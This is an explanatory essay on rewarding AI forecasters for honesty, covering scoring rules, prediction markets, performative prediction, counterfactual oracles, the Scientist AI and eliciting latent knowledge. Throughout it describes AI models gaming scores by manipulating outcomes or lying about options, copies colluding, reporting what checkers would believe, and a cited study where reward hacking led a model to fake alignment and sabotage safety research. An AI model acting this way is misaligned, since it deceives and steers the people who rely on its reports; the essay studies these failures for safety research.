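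Profit on an ordinary exchange is a poorer reward. If a contract costs 60 cents and the model puts the chance at 70%, its expected profit is 10 cents per contract, so its best strategy is to buy as many as it can at that price. The same is true if it puts the chance at 99%, so profit, like a reward for right answers alone, does not reward the model for distinguishing between the two estimates. A limit on bet size, such as the 15% of the account that *Prediction Arena* allowed in any one market, prevents ruin but does not fix this.

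### Can AI traders combine what they know?

A market is most useful when each trader knows something different. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether AI models could answer a yes-or-no question by trading under Hanson's rule. Each of three traders received private clues, and all the clues together settled the question. Each trader had to infer the others' clues from how their trades moved the price.

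In the two easier versions, the final price in the typical market gave the right answer a probability of almost 1. In a harder version it gave 0.73, and in the hardest 0.5, no better than chance. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better on all but the hardest version. On that version they failed about as often as older models, but their prices ended near 0.5 instead of strongly favoring the wrong answer. More capable models earned more, though they earned less when the other traders were also capable. Telling the traders what had worked in earlier markets did not help.

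The traders could also post messages. In 99% of markets, these were shorter on average than their private notes and left information out. A trader who expects to trade again has a reason to keep its evidence secret. Hanson expected traders to publish their evidence after betting, because they profit once others are convinced. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* (Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer, 2009) found some support for this order with human traders. The best arrangement in the experiment gave each piece of information to one trader first and then made it public.

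### Copies of one model

A market made up of copies of one model has less to combine. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B trade under Hanson's rule on questions about common misconceptions. If the correlation between two traders' errors is ρ, then N traders are worth about

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. The correlation was 0.70, so ten copies were worth 1.4 forecasters, and even a thousand would have been worth only 1.4. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

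Much of the similarity came from training on human preferences, which raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models. Traders from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. The models were small, followed a fixed betting rule and were nearly always overconfident, so these figures may not hold for stronger models. But if every trader makes the same mistake about the data filter, nobody profits by correcting it and the price will look stable.

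Copying the market price is a related problem. Gu and colleagues found that 94% of Gemini 3's forecasts were within 15 percentage points of that price. Hanson's rule removes the reward for copying, but it doesn't give traders the independent evidence they lack.

### Thin trading and slow claims

Most money in prediction markets goes to a few popular questions. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives* reports that one Kalshi contract on which party would control the US House of Representatives drew $424,000, more than the total for 24 contracts on individual districts. A subsidy can keep prices available for unpopular claims, but a few traders' mistakes can still determine the price.

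Claims that take years to settle also tie up traders' money. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports pilot simulations in which AI traders told to avoid risk rarely used the market and mostly put their money elsewhere. Hanson answers that traders needn't wait for the outcome. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift took decades to win acceptance, but he or his children could have sold his bets at a profit as the evidence improved. However, a trader who plans to sell early has to predict what other traders will come to believe, and those traders may take a long time to correct a mistake.

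### Manipulation

A trader may accept a loss in order to move the price. Suppose a model trades to get the engineers to adopt its filter, and moves the price from 70% to 90% although its own estimate is 70%. If that estimate is right and b = $100, the model loses $15.40 on average, and a trader who moves the price back gains the same amount on average. Hanson argues that manipulators therefore attract better-informed traders, who can profit by correcting the price.

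Much of the earlier evidence supported him. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarises laboratory markets in which traders expected biased bets and allowed for them, and historical attempts at manipulation whose effects soon faded. But it is hard to know what a historical price would have been without the manipulation.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. They took 817 markets on Manifold, where traders at the time played mainly for reputation and charity, and raised the price by 5 percentage points in some, lowered it in others and left the rest alone. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly within a week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders or if another platform offered the same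 question. A follow-up with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars gave similar results. Larger changes might have faded faster, because a price that is off by 5 points is still plausible.

These results suggest that corrections work only when other traders have independent reasons to doubt the price. Copies of the manipulating model might have no such reasons, or might share its aim. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* adds that much of the evidence that prices are accurate comes from markets with strict betting limits, and that well-funded traders may keep a price inaccurate for long periods.

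The sponsor can make manipulation more expensive by raising b. Suppose getting the filter adopted is worth $1,000 to the model. For pushing the price from 70% to 90% to cost the model more than that on average, b would have to be about $6,500, and the sponsor could then lose up to $4,500.

### Causing the event and trading on secrets

Traders can also profit by changing the outcome. In February 2026, Polymarket began offering contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over five minutes. Dai and colleagues found that traders then began making large Bitcoin trades on another exchange in the last ten seconds before each contract settled. A side with at least a 90% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when an unusually large burst of trading went against it.

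Large late trades could change the result whatever their motive, so the better evidence of manipulation is that the Bitcoin price partly reversed within ten seconds. That would not happen if the trades reflected real news. The researchers identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods and broke even at other times, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

In August 2026, Polymarket changed the rules and soon began settling the contracts on the average price over the last minute. 921 suspected accounts made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. The researchers had picked these accounts because they had profited, so some decline was likely anyway, but the bursts of trading also largely disappeared.

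Hanson acknowledged this danger, giving the example of someone who bets on another person's death and then murders them. He would restrict betting only where the risk of harm was especially high, and thought most questions about nature were safe because nobody can change the answer. The question about the data filter is less safe because a trader with access to the test could tamper with it. Averaging several training runs would make it harder to profit by interfering with one of them.

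Inside information, by contrast, can make the price more accurate. If a model has secretly tested the filter on a small scale, its trades bring the price closer to the truth, and a sponsor may be glad to pay for that. On an ordinary exchange, though, the model's profit comes from less informed traders, who may stop trading if they keep losing. Hanson worried mainly that an employee would trade on a laboratory's result before the laboratory could, taking away the laboratory's reward for the work. He proposed keeping private records of trades that investigators could inspect.

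### Disputed settlement

Traders can disagree about whether a claim came true. If one training run shows a cut of 2.3 points and another shows 1.8, a contract on a cut of "at least two points" must specify how many runs count and how to combine them. When the wording is ambiguous, traders have to predict the judge's decision as well as the result, as in market making.

Hanson suggested letting judges declare a claim too vague to settle or divide the payment when the evidence is mixed. To keep judges honest, he would make them bet part of their fee that a later, more expensive panel would reach the same verdict. Traders could also bet on the same claim under different judges. If one judge's contracts always cost more, the traders probably expect that judge to be biased.

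## Predictions that change what they predict

Traders sometimes profit by tampering with the event they have bet on, but a forecaster can change an outcome just by publishing a forecast. A forecast of high inflation, for example, can lead people to spend sooner, which pushes prices up. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) also gives the examples of crime forecasts that change where police go and mortality forecasts that change how people use healthcare.

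When a forecast affects the outcome, even a proper scoring rule may reward a model more for making the world easier to predict than for predicting it accurately.

### When the honest report scores worst

Suppose the engineers put more work into the data filter when the model's forecast is high, and lose interest when it is low. If the model reports a probability of p, the chance that the filter works becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. A report of 70% makes the chance 66%, so the forecast is wrong once the engineers act on it. Only a report of 50% stays accurate, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. A report that is still accurate after people react to it is called a fixed point.

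The model's expected Brier loss is

(0.1 + 0.8p)(1 − p)² + (0.9 − 0.8p)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p)

| Reported chance | Actual chance that the filter works | Error | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 points | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 5 points | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | none | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 5 points | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 10 points | 0.10 |

The accurate report, 50%, has the worst expected score. If p is the reported chance and t the actual chance, the expected loss is still the event's uncertainty, t(1 − t), plus the penalty for misreporting, (p − t)². Normally a forecaster can reduce only the penalty, but here the report also changes t. Moving the report from 50% to 100% adds 0.01 to the penalty but cuts the uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.09. A report of 0% scores equally well, so the model is rewarded as much for getting the filter abandoned as for getting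 it working.

The distortion shrinks when the forecast has less influence. Suppose that raising the forecast by 10 points raises the actual chance by only 2 points, and that the fixed point is 70%. The model then scores best by reporting about 77%, which makes the actual chance about 71%.

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that such distortions are the normal case. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they proved, there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other report scores better. If the way outcomes respond to forecasts varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%. They also limited the size of the error. For a yes-or-no claim under the Brier score, the best-scoring report satisfies

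|p − t| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|

where L is the most that the actual chance can move for each point of change in the forecast. In the example with the 77% report, L is 0.2 and the error is exactly at this limit.

In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated situations, the distance between the best-scoring report and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10. An error of that size could mean overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by the same amount.

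For yes-or-no claims, scoring rules designed by Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as the developer wants, if the developer knows the limit on the forecast's influence. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%, and a model trained under such a rule might forecast badly near 50%. They proved that every rule that makes the error equally small has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

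### When several reports would come true

Some situations have more than one fixed point. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. Their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the AI scores equally well with 10% and 90% and has no reason to prefer 10%, the forecast under which the bank would probably survive.

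Training can avoid rewarding this choice if it treats each outcome as if the forecast had not affected it, and moves the forecast towards that outcome. In the filter example, a forecast of 70% leads to a 66% chance, a forecast of 66% leads to a 63% chance, and repeated corrections end at 50%. In the bank example, they end at 10% if the first forecast is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above. Because the first forecast determines where the corrections end, the model gains nothing by preferring one ending, but it may still forecast a bank run that its own forecast has caused.

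Prediction markets can have a similar effect. Oesterheld and colleagues found that if each trader has only a small share of the market, the price settles close to a fixed point, because a small trader cannot move the price enough to gain much from the price's effect on the world.

### How a model could come to exploit its influence

Training on past events gives a model no practice at influencing outcomes, because the outcomes have already happened. Hudson describes four ways a model could still come to exploit its influence without anyone intending it.

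A model may search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score, either because developers built it to search or because it learned to. If it includes the effects of publishing in its calculation, a forecast of 100% for the filter will have a higher expected score than a forecast of 50%.

Selection can have the same result without any planning by the model. Suppose a company tries two versions of a forecaster, an honest one and one that tends to give extreme forecasts. When engineers respond to the forecasts as in the filter example, the extreme version gets an average Brier score of 0.10 and the honest one gets 0.25. The company keeps the extreme version because its record looks better. Competition between companies could also favour such forecasters.

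A model trained only on past events might also generalise badly. During training, its forecasts can't influence events, so aiming for a high score is the same as aiming for accuracy. The model could learn to aim for the score and keep doing so once people act on its forecasts. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list several things that a language model might be internally, including a model of the world and an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy. They argue that we can't tell how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations just from knowing that developers trained it to predict.

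Finally, developers may build future powerful models by a process other than today's gradual adjustments, and that process might reward influence directly.

These arguments are about what could happen, and some require stronger assumptions than others. Selection requires only that a developer compare track records, which is common practice. Generalisation requires the model to have acquired a goal that its training never distinguished from plain accuracy.

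### Predicting the result of each action

Forecasts mostly change outcomes by changing what people do. The engineers could therefore ask for conditional predictions, which state what would happen if the engineers took a given action. The prediction has to describe the action in enough detail that the forecast can't change how it is carried out. In the filter example, it would have to specify how much work the engineers will put in, since the forecast could otherwise affect the outcome by changing their effort.

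Conditional predictions create a new problem because they can influence which action people choose. Hudson recounts an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), adapted here to two data filters. Filter A has a 50% chance of working and filter B has a 25% chance. The engineers can try only one, so they choose the one with the higher forecast. They then reward the forecaster for its prediction about that filter, using the log score, where higher is better.

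If the forecaster is honest, the engineers try filter A, and the expected score is

0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5 = −0.69

If it says that filter A has only a 20% chance and is honest about filter B, they try filter B, and the expected score is

0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 = −0.56

The forecaster gets a better score by lying about filter A, the better filter. The lie leads people to choose the worse filter, whose failure is easier to predict. Because nobody tries filter A, the false prediction about it is never scored.

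Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can remove this incentive for a single forecaster. Decision markets, in which people choose an action based on traders' prices for each option's results, can have the same problem.

### Random choices and payment by results

One remedy is to choose partly at random. According to Hudson, Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision-maker can get accurate conditional predictions by giving every action some chance of being chosen. Suppose the engineers try the filter with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other filter 10% of the time. As in random auditing, they divide each score by the probability of the choice they made. The expected reward is then the sum of the expected scores for the two filters, regardless of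 which has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts have an expected reward of −1.26, which is higher than the −1.48 for lying about filter A.

The drawback is that the engineers must try the worse filter a tenth of the time. That is tolerable with filters, but Hudson points out that people often cannot commit to taking a terrible action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. Making the bad choices very rare doesn't solve the problem in training, because the model then needs an enormous amount of data to learn from them.

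Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) instead let the expert choose the action and reward the expert in proportion to how good the result is for the decision-maker. Hudson also describes this approach. If a working filter is worth one point, choosing filter A earns the expert 0.5 points on average and choosing filter B earns 0.25, so the expert's interests match the engineers'.

This requires the engineers to put a value on every possible result, including any harm that the average error rate doesn't show. The method can also fail when the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or can honestly report. The engineers may also want the probabilities themselves, for example to decide whether either filter is worth trying.

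### Scoring predictions that nobody reads

A forecast can't influence anyone who never sees it. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) uses this fact in a design called the counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. The system occasionally hides the answer from everyone, at random, and the AI can earn a reward only when the answer is hidden. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the incentive to manipulate disappears because what happens after people read an answer has no effect on the reward.

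Suppose the filter has a 30% chance of working if the engineers see no forecast. The AI does best by reporting 30%. When the engineers read the report, the chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 34%. The report correctly gives the chance without a forecast, but it is slightly too low once the engineers have read it.

Counterfactual oracles have an advantage when the prediction is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If an AI warns that a server will probably fail and the engineers repair it, an ordinary scoring rule penalises the warning. A counterfactual oracle avoids this penalty because it is scored only when nobody saw its warning.

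The main drawback is that the method needs a lot of data. If the system hides one answer in 100, collecting 10,000 scored forecasts takes about a million questions, and people must do without the hidden answers even when they need them. The method is also of little use for actions that people would take only on the AI's advice. If the engineers would never try filter B without a forecast, a prediction about filter B is never scored. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version that hides answers only in an imaginary world the AI uses for planning, so users still get every answer. That version depends on the AI planning in the imaginary world as designed.

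Armstrong and O'Rorke also describe an AI that may only choose from a short list of safe answers. People can read these answers, so the method is unsuitable for questions where naming a possibility makes it much more likely. It can help a developer choose between projects. The developer funds the project the AI recommends and another chosen at random, and rewards the AI for how much better its recommendation does. For the data filters, this would mean paying for two $10,000 tests instead of one.

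### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's own remedy is to give two or more forecasters a zero-sum reward:

reward = own score − average score of the other forecasters

The engineers take the more favourable forecast for each filter, then try the filter that comes out best. The table shows what this does to the lie about filter A when both forecasters honestly give filter B a 25% chance:

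| First forecaster's report on A | Second forecaster's report on A | Filter the engineers try | First forecaster's expected reward | Second forecaster's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | A | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| 20% | 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

If only one forecaster lies about filter A, the engineers still try that filter, and the liar loses to its honest opponent. If both lie, the engineers try filter B, but neither forecaster gains, because filter B is more predictable and raises both scores equally. Either one could then gain 0.22 by telling the truth about filter A. A forecaster also loses if it exaggerates filter B's chances. If it gives filter B a 60% chance, the engineers choose that filter, but the forecaster loses to its opponent's honest 25% by 0.25 on average.

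Hudson proved that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing its report, the engineers choose the best action and every forecast for that action is honest. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The result still holds if the engineers average two forecasters' reports, but larger groups need extra conditions.

The forecasts for actions that nobody takes may remain inaccurate. To get honest forecasts for those actions too, the engineers can sometimes choose at random among the actions they find acceptable. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires them to risk an action they consider disastrous.

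The scheme can also handle actions described in great detail. If there were 1,024 possible combinations of filter, settings and effort, the engineers could ask the forecasters to compare one half of the list with the other, keep the better half, and repeat, reaching the best option in ten comparisons.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a small neural network set the true probabilities. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing a simulated decision-maker. Without the zero-sum reward, a model's predictions became more accurate for the actions the decision-maker took. Accuracy across all actions improved at first but then became much worse, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum reward, both measures of accuracy and the decision-maker's results improved throughout training.

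A second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training with two different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. Hudson suggests this is because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions. These results show that the incentive works as the theory predicts in a simple environment, but not how often ordinary training would produce manipulation, since the experiment built it in.

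The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and private information can again give them a reason to lie. Suppose both forecasters know that filter A has a 50% chance of success, but only the first has run a small test showing that filter B's chance is 45%. The second still says 25%. If the first forecaster is honest, the engineers try filter A and that forecaster's expected reward is zero. If it reports 51% for filter B, the engineers try the worse filter, and it can expect to beat its opponent by 0.09 because it knows more about filter B.

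Hudson's experiment partly addressed this by randomly switching off parts of the model to produce two different predictions, and manipulation did not return. But neither prediction was based on lasting knowledge that the other lacked. As in debate, two copies with a shared aim might also collude, and here they would get the same reward for lying together as for being honest together.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

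These remedies change how a forecaster earns its reward. LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to train a predictor, called the Scientist AI, that is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and says the project aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

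*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. It lists requirements the system must meet, but leaves several of the methods for meeting them to later work.

Before training, software would label every record as either an observed fact or something that somebody said. Logged error rates from a filter test would count as facts. An engineer's message that the filter works well would count only as evidence that the engineer wrote it. To explain the message, the predictor must also estimate whether the filter works well. The aim is for the predictor to answer questions about the filter with its own estimate instead of imitating what an engineer would say.

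Training penalises the predictor for departing from the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from some initial assumptions and a fixed collection of data. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for statements about the whole world, so developers would have to approximate it.

Developers must not reward or select a version of the predictor based on what happens after people use its answers. They may record those events and include them in the data for a later training run, but they must not keep the version whose published forecasts turned out best. The extreme filter forecaster beat the honest one through that kind of selection.

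The predictor can still account for its own influence. Developers train it to answer questions such as "If we published a forecast of q, how likely would the filter be to work?" Separate software then looks for a forecast that would stay accurate after publication. With the filter, the predictor would answer 0.1 + 0.8q, so the software would publish 50%. With the bank, the software would find three forecasts that would stay accurate, and could publish 10% because it does the least harm. People can inspect and change the software's preference among forecasts, whereas a scoring rule creates preferences as a side effect.

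The software also withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that publishing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

### What the guarantee assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of the specified harm beyond an acceptable limit, even with the guardrail. They prove that at every stage of training

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

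When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far they are from the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical messages for each, so it would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages as safe. If each misjudgement had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

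The example depends heavily on the errors being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. A single tendency to underrate slow, cumulative harm could cause all 10,000 errors. The paper accepts that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors lie along the directions in which predictors with similar losses vary most.

The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that favours harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. But the theorem assumes a limit on C, and the rest of the proof is a few lines of algebra. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small. Randomly initialised networks also almost never predict as well as trained ones, so the groups that matter most would be hard to sample.

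The formal definition of indifference to consequences also permits some kinds of steering. It requires a predictor to treat equally likely, mirror-image futures alike. In the paper's example, forecasts influence whether a number moves up or down. The predictor can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it just as strongly towards −5. But the definition allows it to hold the number at zero, as the paper acknowledges. By the same symmetry, it allows the predictor to drive the number away from zero in both directions.

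The guarantee covers only danger that comes from the predictor itself, not misuse, harm from honest mistakes, or interactions between several predictors. The guardrail must also be good enough when the predictor matches its target perfectly. If the data contain too little evidence of a hazard, even an honest predictor will underestimate it. Many answers that each pass the guardrail could also add up to an unacceptable risk.

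### Objections to the Scientist AI

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system that cannot act will be worse at science than one that can. Correlations alone often can't show what causes what, so scientists intervene to find out. This is a stronger objection to the system's speed than to its basic design, because its data can include experiments run by people or other AIs. The predictor could also estimate how informative a proposed filter test would be, but it would have to wait for someone to run the test and for a later training run to include the result. A rival AI could experiment and learn continuously.

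In a discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, one reader argued that a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself. The reader also thought that, even without any hidden aim, something equivalent to lasting goals could arise wherever the predictor's model of the world was wrong. The 2026 paper accepts that the predictor will model its own effects. It answers the second point by arguing that harmful patterns of error should be extremely rare, so whether the objection holds depends on the estimates of R and C.

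The predictor's reports might also leave out some of what it knows. According to a summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. The paper's claim is more cautious, because it allows that the predictor's internal workings could contain beliefs it can't express in words. The design requires the predictor to explain its estimates in written statements and penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. This makes a false explanation harder to sustain, but a consistent one could still be incomplete.

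There is also a practical obstacle. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data, but the design does not start from an existing language model, so developers would have to relabel a vast amount of text and train a new model from scratch. The paper suggests a cheaper experiment, retraining an existing model on relabelled data. To test the claim about accuracy, engineers could give the original and retrained models the records of past filter tests and compare their forecasts on filters whose results had been held back. To test the claim about influence, they would also need to publish some of the forecasts, hide others at random, and compare what happened.

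## Claims that no outcome or experiment will settle

For many important claims, no result will arrive in time to reward anyone. The engineers might want to know whether the data filter will make models harder to control ten years from now, but the answer would come too late. They might want to know whether a model trained on the filtered data would help someone seize power, but giving a model a real chance to help with a coup is too dangerous. They might also want to know whether a lower error rate is worth the loss of text in rare languages, but no measurement can establish how much rare languages matter.

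Random audits don't help with claims that can never be tested. Developers can instead reward accuracy on the claims they can check and hope that honesty carries over to the rest. Or they can reward a model based on other forecasters' reports, which are available even when outcomes are not.

### Reporting what a checker would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, in which Christiano and colleagues described the AI that tampers with cameras, explains why honesty might not carry over to claims that people can't check. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions about what an AI knows, and grade its answers in situations that people understand. The model could learn either to report what the AI knows or to predict what a person checking the answer would believe and report that, and both would get full marks as long as the checkers are right.

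In the data filter example, the habits lead to different answers when test questions leak into the training data and the engineers can't tell. The table shows how each model would answer the question "Did the filter really improve the model?"

| Situation | Model that reports what it knows | Model that reports what the engineers would believe |
|---|---|---|
| The filter works | Yes | Yes |
| It leaked test questions, and the engineers can find the leak | No | No |
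| It leaked test questions, and the engineers can't find the leak | No | Yes |

More training on the first two situations would not separate the models, because they earn the same reward in both. Scoring answers against measurements instead of people's opinions does not solve the problem either. A model trained that way might learn to report what the instruments will show, and its training would not determine its answers where there is no instrument. A capable model might also learn to recognise which claims people can check, and be honest only about those.

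Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the honest habit, such as penalising models that need more computation to answer. For each one, they described a situation in which it would fail. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so their counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce the dishonest habit.

### Evidence that habits carry over

Some good habits carry over to questions that developers don't reward. Chandak and colleagues found that training models to forecast news events also improved their calibration on several popular benchmarks whose questions differed from those used in training. Damani and colleagues found a similar effect with a reward based on models' stated confidence.

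Bad behaviour learned on one kind of task can also spread to others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage AI safety research. Safety training on chat-style conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but some of the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent. The model improved mainly in the kind of situation that the training covered, which is close to the failure developers should fear with unsettled claims.

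Neither project shows what a model will say about a claim that nobody can check. The benchmarks in the calibration tests have known answers, so the improvement carried over from one kind of checkable question to another. A model could be well calibrated on exam questions and still tell engineers what they want to hear about the next ten years. The cheating experiment shows that rewarding dishonest work can cause wider damage, but it doesn't show that rewarding accurate work has equally broad benefits.

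A more direct test would use claims that look impossible to check but whose truth the researchers secretly know. They could train a model on ordinary filter results, then ask it about harms that nobody appears to have measured. Honest answers would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the researchers can run this test only on claims they can check.

### Testing rules of reasoning

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman proposed extending trust in AIs from easy questions to hard ones by requiring their reasoning to follow rules that have already proved reliable on questions with known answers. An AI might have to state its hypothesis before seeing the data, ask whether it would reach the same conclusion if the political parties were swapped, and report what other reasonable analyses of the data would have shown.

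Another model could check whether an argument follows the rules, much as Anthropic's constitutional AI method uses a model to compare responses against written principles. Researchers would then measure which rules make AIs more accurate. Shulman wants the final set of rules to be small and simple, because a huge rulebook could contain the answers its writers preferred.

Shulman's best evidence that a simple rule can help comes from science. He says about half the studies in prestigious journals replicate, whereas Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results are known, replicate about as often as they should. But the scientists who wrote those reports were mostly not trying to get around the rule. Shulman acknowledges that if every journal adopted it, some scientists might invent data.

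#### Training an AI to break the rules

The next step is therefore to train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules. If it can get a falsehood accepted, the researchers strengthen the rules and try again. They want rules under which an AI can succeed by telling the truth but not by lying. Shulman cites an early experiment of this kind by Redwood Research, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in computer code. The safeguards helped but did not catch everything.

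This step is the most convincing part of the proposal because it tests for failures instead of assuming that honesty carries over. However, rules that defeat one deceptive AI may not defeat a more capable one. The researchers also can't run the test on the hard claims themselves, because they can recognise a successful lie only when they know the truth.

An AI can also mislead people without saying anything false. For example, a report on the filter could list only the tests on which the model improved. Shulman suggests measuring what readers come to believe about related facts that people can look up, such as official figures for wheat production in Iowa. The engineers could ask readers to guess the results the report left out, and penalise the AI if the report made their guesses worse.

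#### Predicting past discoveries

Shulman would then test the rules on history by asking whether an AI that followed them, with only the information available in 1900, could have predicted quantum mechanics or modern AI. These questions resemble the ones people now ask about the distant future, but their answers are known.

The drawback, he points out, is that there is only one history. If developers train a model on the question about quantum mechanics, it also learns something about whether nuclear weapons are possible, so that question is no longer a clean test. He would therefore train the model to forecast using large sets of nearly independent events, such as what happens to each of a million workers next year, and save the great discoveries for testing it.

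A short list of discoveries becomes unreliable, even as a check, once researchers have tested many sets of rules on it. If they try 100 sets on ten yes-or-no questions, and none is better than guessing, there is still about a 66% chance that at least one set will get nine or more right. The researchers also know how history turned out, so they may unknowingly favour rules that would have led to the right answers.

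#### Comparing rivals' models

Finally, Shulman argues that rival parties could build such systems separately and compare the answers. Computer scientists on the left and the right would each train a model to predict the world accurately, then look inside it for the concepts it uses to represent what is true. He expects the models to give the same answers, just as scientists of different religions agree on when the dinosaurs lived. Voters who could not follow the technical work could still see that political opponents had reached the same answer.

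Agreement of this kind would be good evidence that neither party had rigged its model, but weaker evidence that the answer is right, because both models would probably have learned from much of the same text and could share its mistakes. Looking inside the models would help only if researchers could tell a model's idea of what is true from its idea of what people believe, a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* leaves open.

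Rival training is also hardest when one country or company is far ahead in AI, which is when it matters most. Shulman notes that the others then can't build an equally good model, and the leader may refuse to share its own. The weaker side could have its model cross-examine the stronger side's model, much as in debate. He thinks this might settle some critical questions, but would be less useful than a model that both sides trusted.

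### Peer prediction

Rewards can also be based directly on other forecasters' reports. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards a report according to how well it predicts someone else's report.

Suppose two AIs read different samples of the text the filter removed, looking for signs that the filter will make future models harder to control. Both start 90% sure the filter is safe, and each sample points to the right answer 80% of the time. An AI that finds a warning sign lowers its estimate to 69%. It still sees a 62% chance that the other AI will say "safe", so a simple reward for agreement would encourage it to hide the warning.

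Peer prediction removes this incentive by converting each report into a forecast of the other report. An AI that finds a reassuring sign should expect the other to say "safe" 78% of the time. The scheme therefore treats a report of "safe" as a 78% forecast and a report of "unsafe" as a 62% forecast, and applies the Brier score to whatever the other AI reports. If the other AI is honest, the expected losses are:

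| What the AI found | Expected loss if it reports "safe" | Expected loss if it reports "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| A reassuring sign | 0.169 | 0.198 |
| A warning sign | 0.265 | 0.237 |

Lower is better, so the honest report is best in both cases. An AI can benefit from reporting a warning even when it expects the other AI to disagree.

Honesty here is an equilibrium, meaning that neither AI can do better by being dishonest while the other is honest. The result depends on both AIs having the same initial beliefs (a common prior), and in this version the designer must know those beliefs to set the 78% and 62% figures. What one AI sees must also help predict what the other will report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a scheme for eliciting honest grades that failed because it broke this last condition. It scored each grader against a statistic unrelated to what that grader had seen, so a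 grader who always gave the same grade scored at least as well as an honest one.

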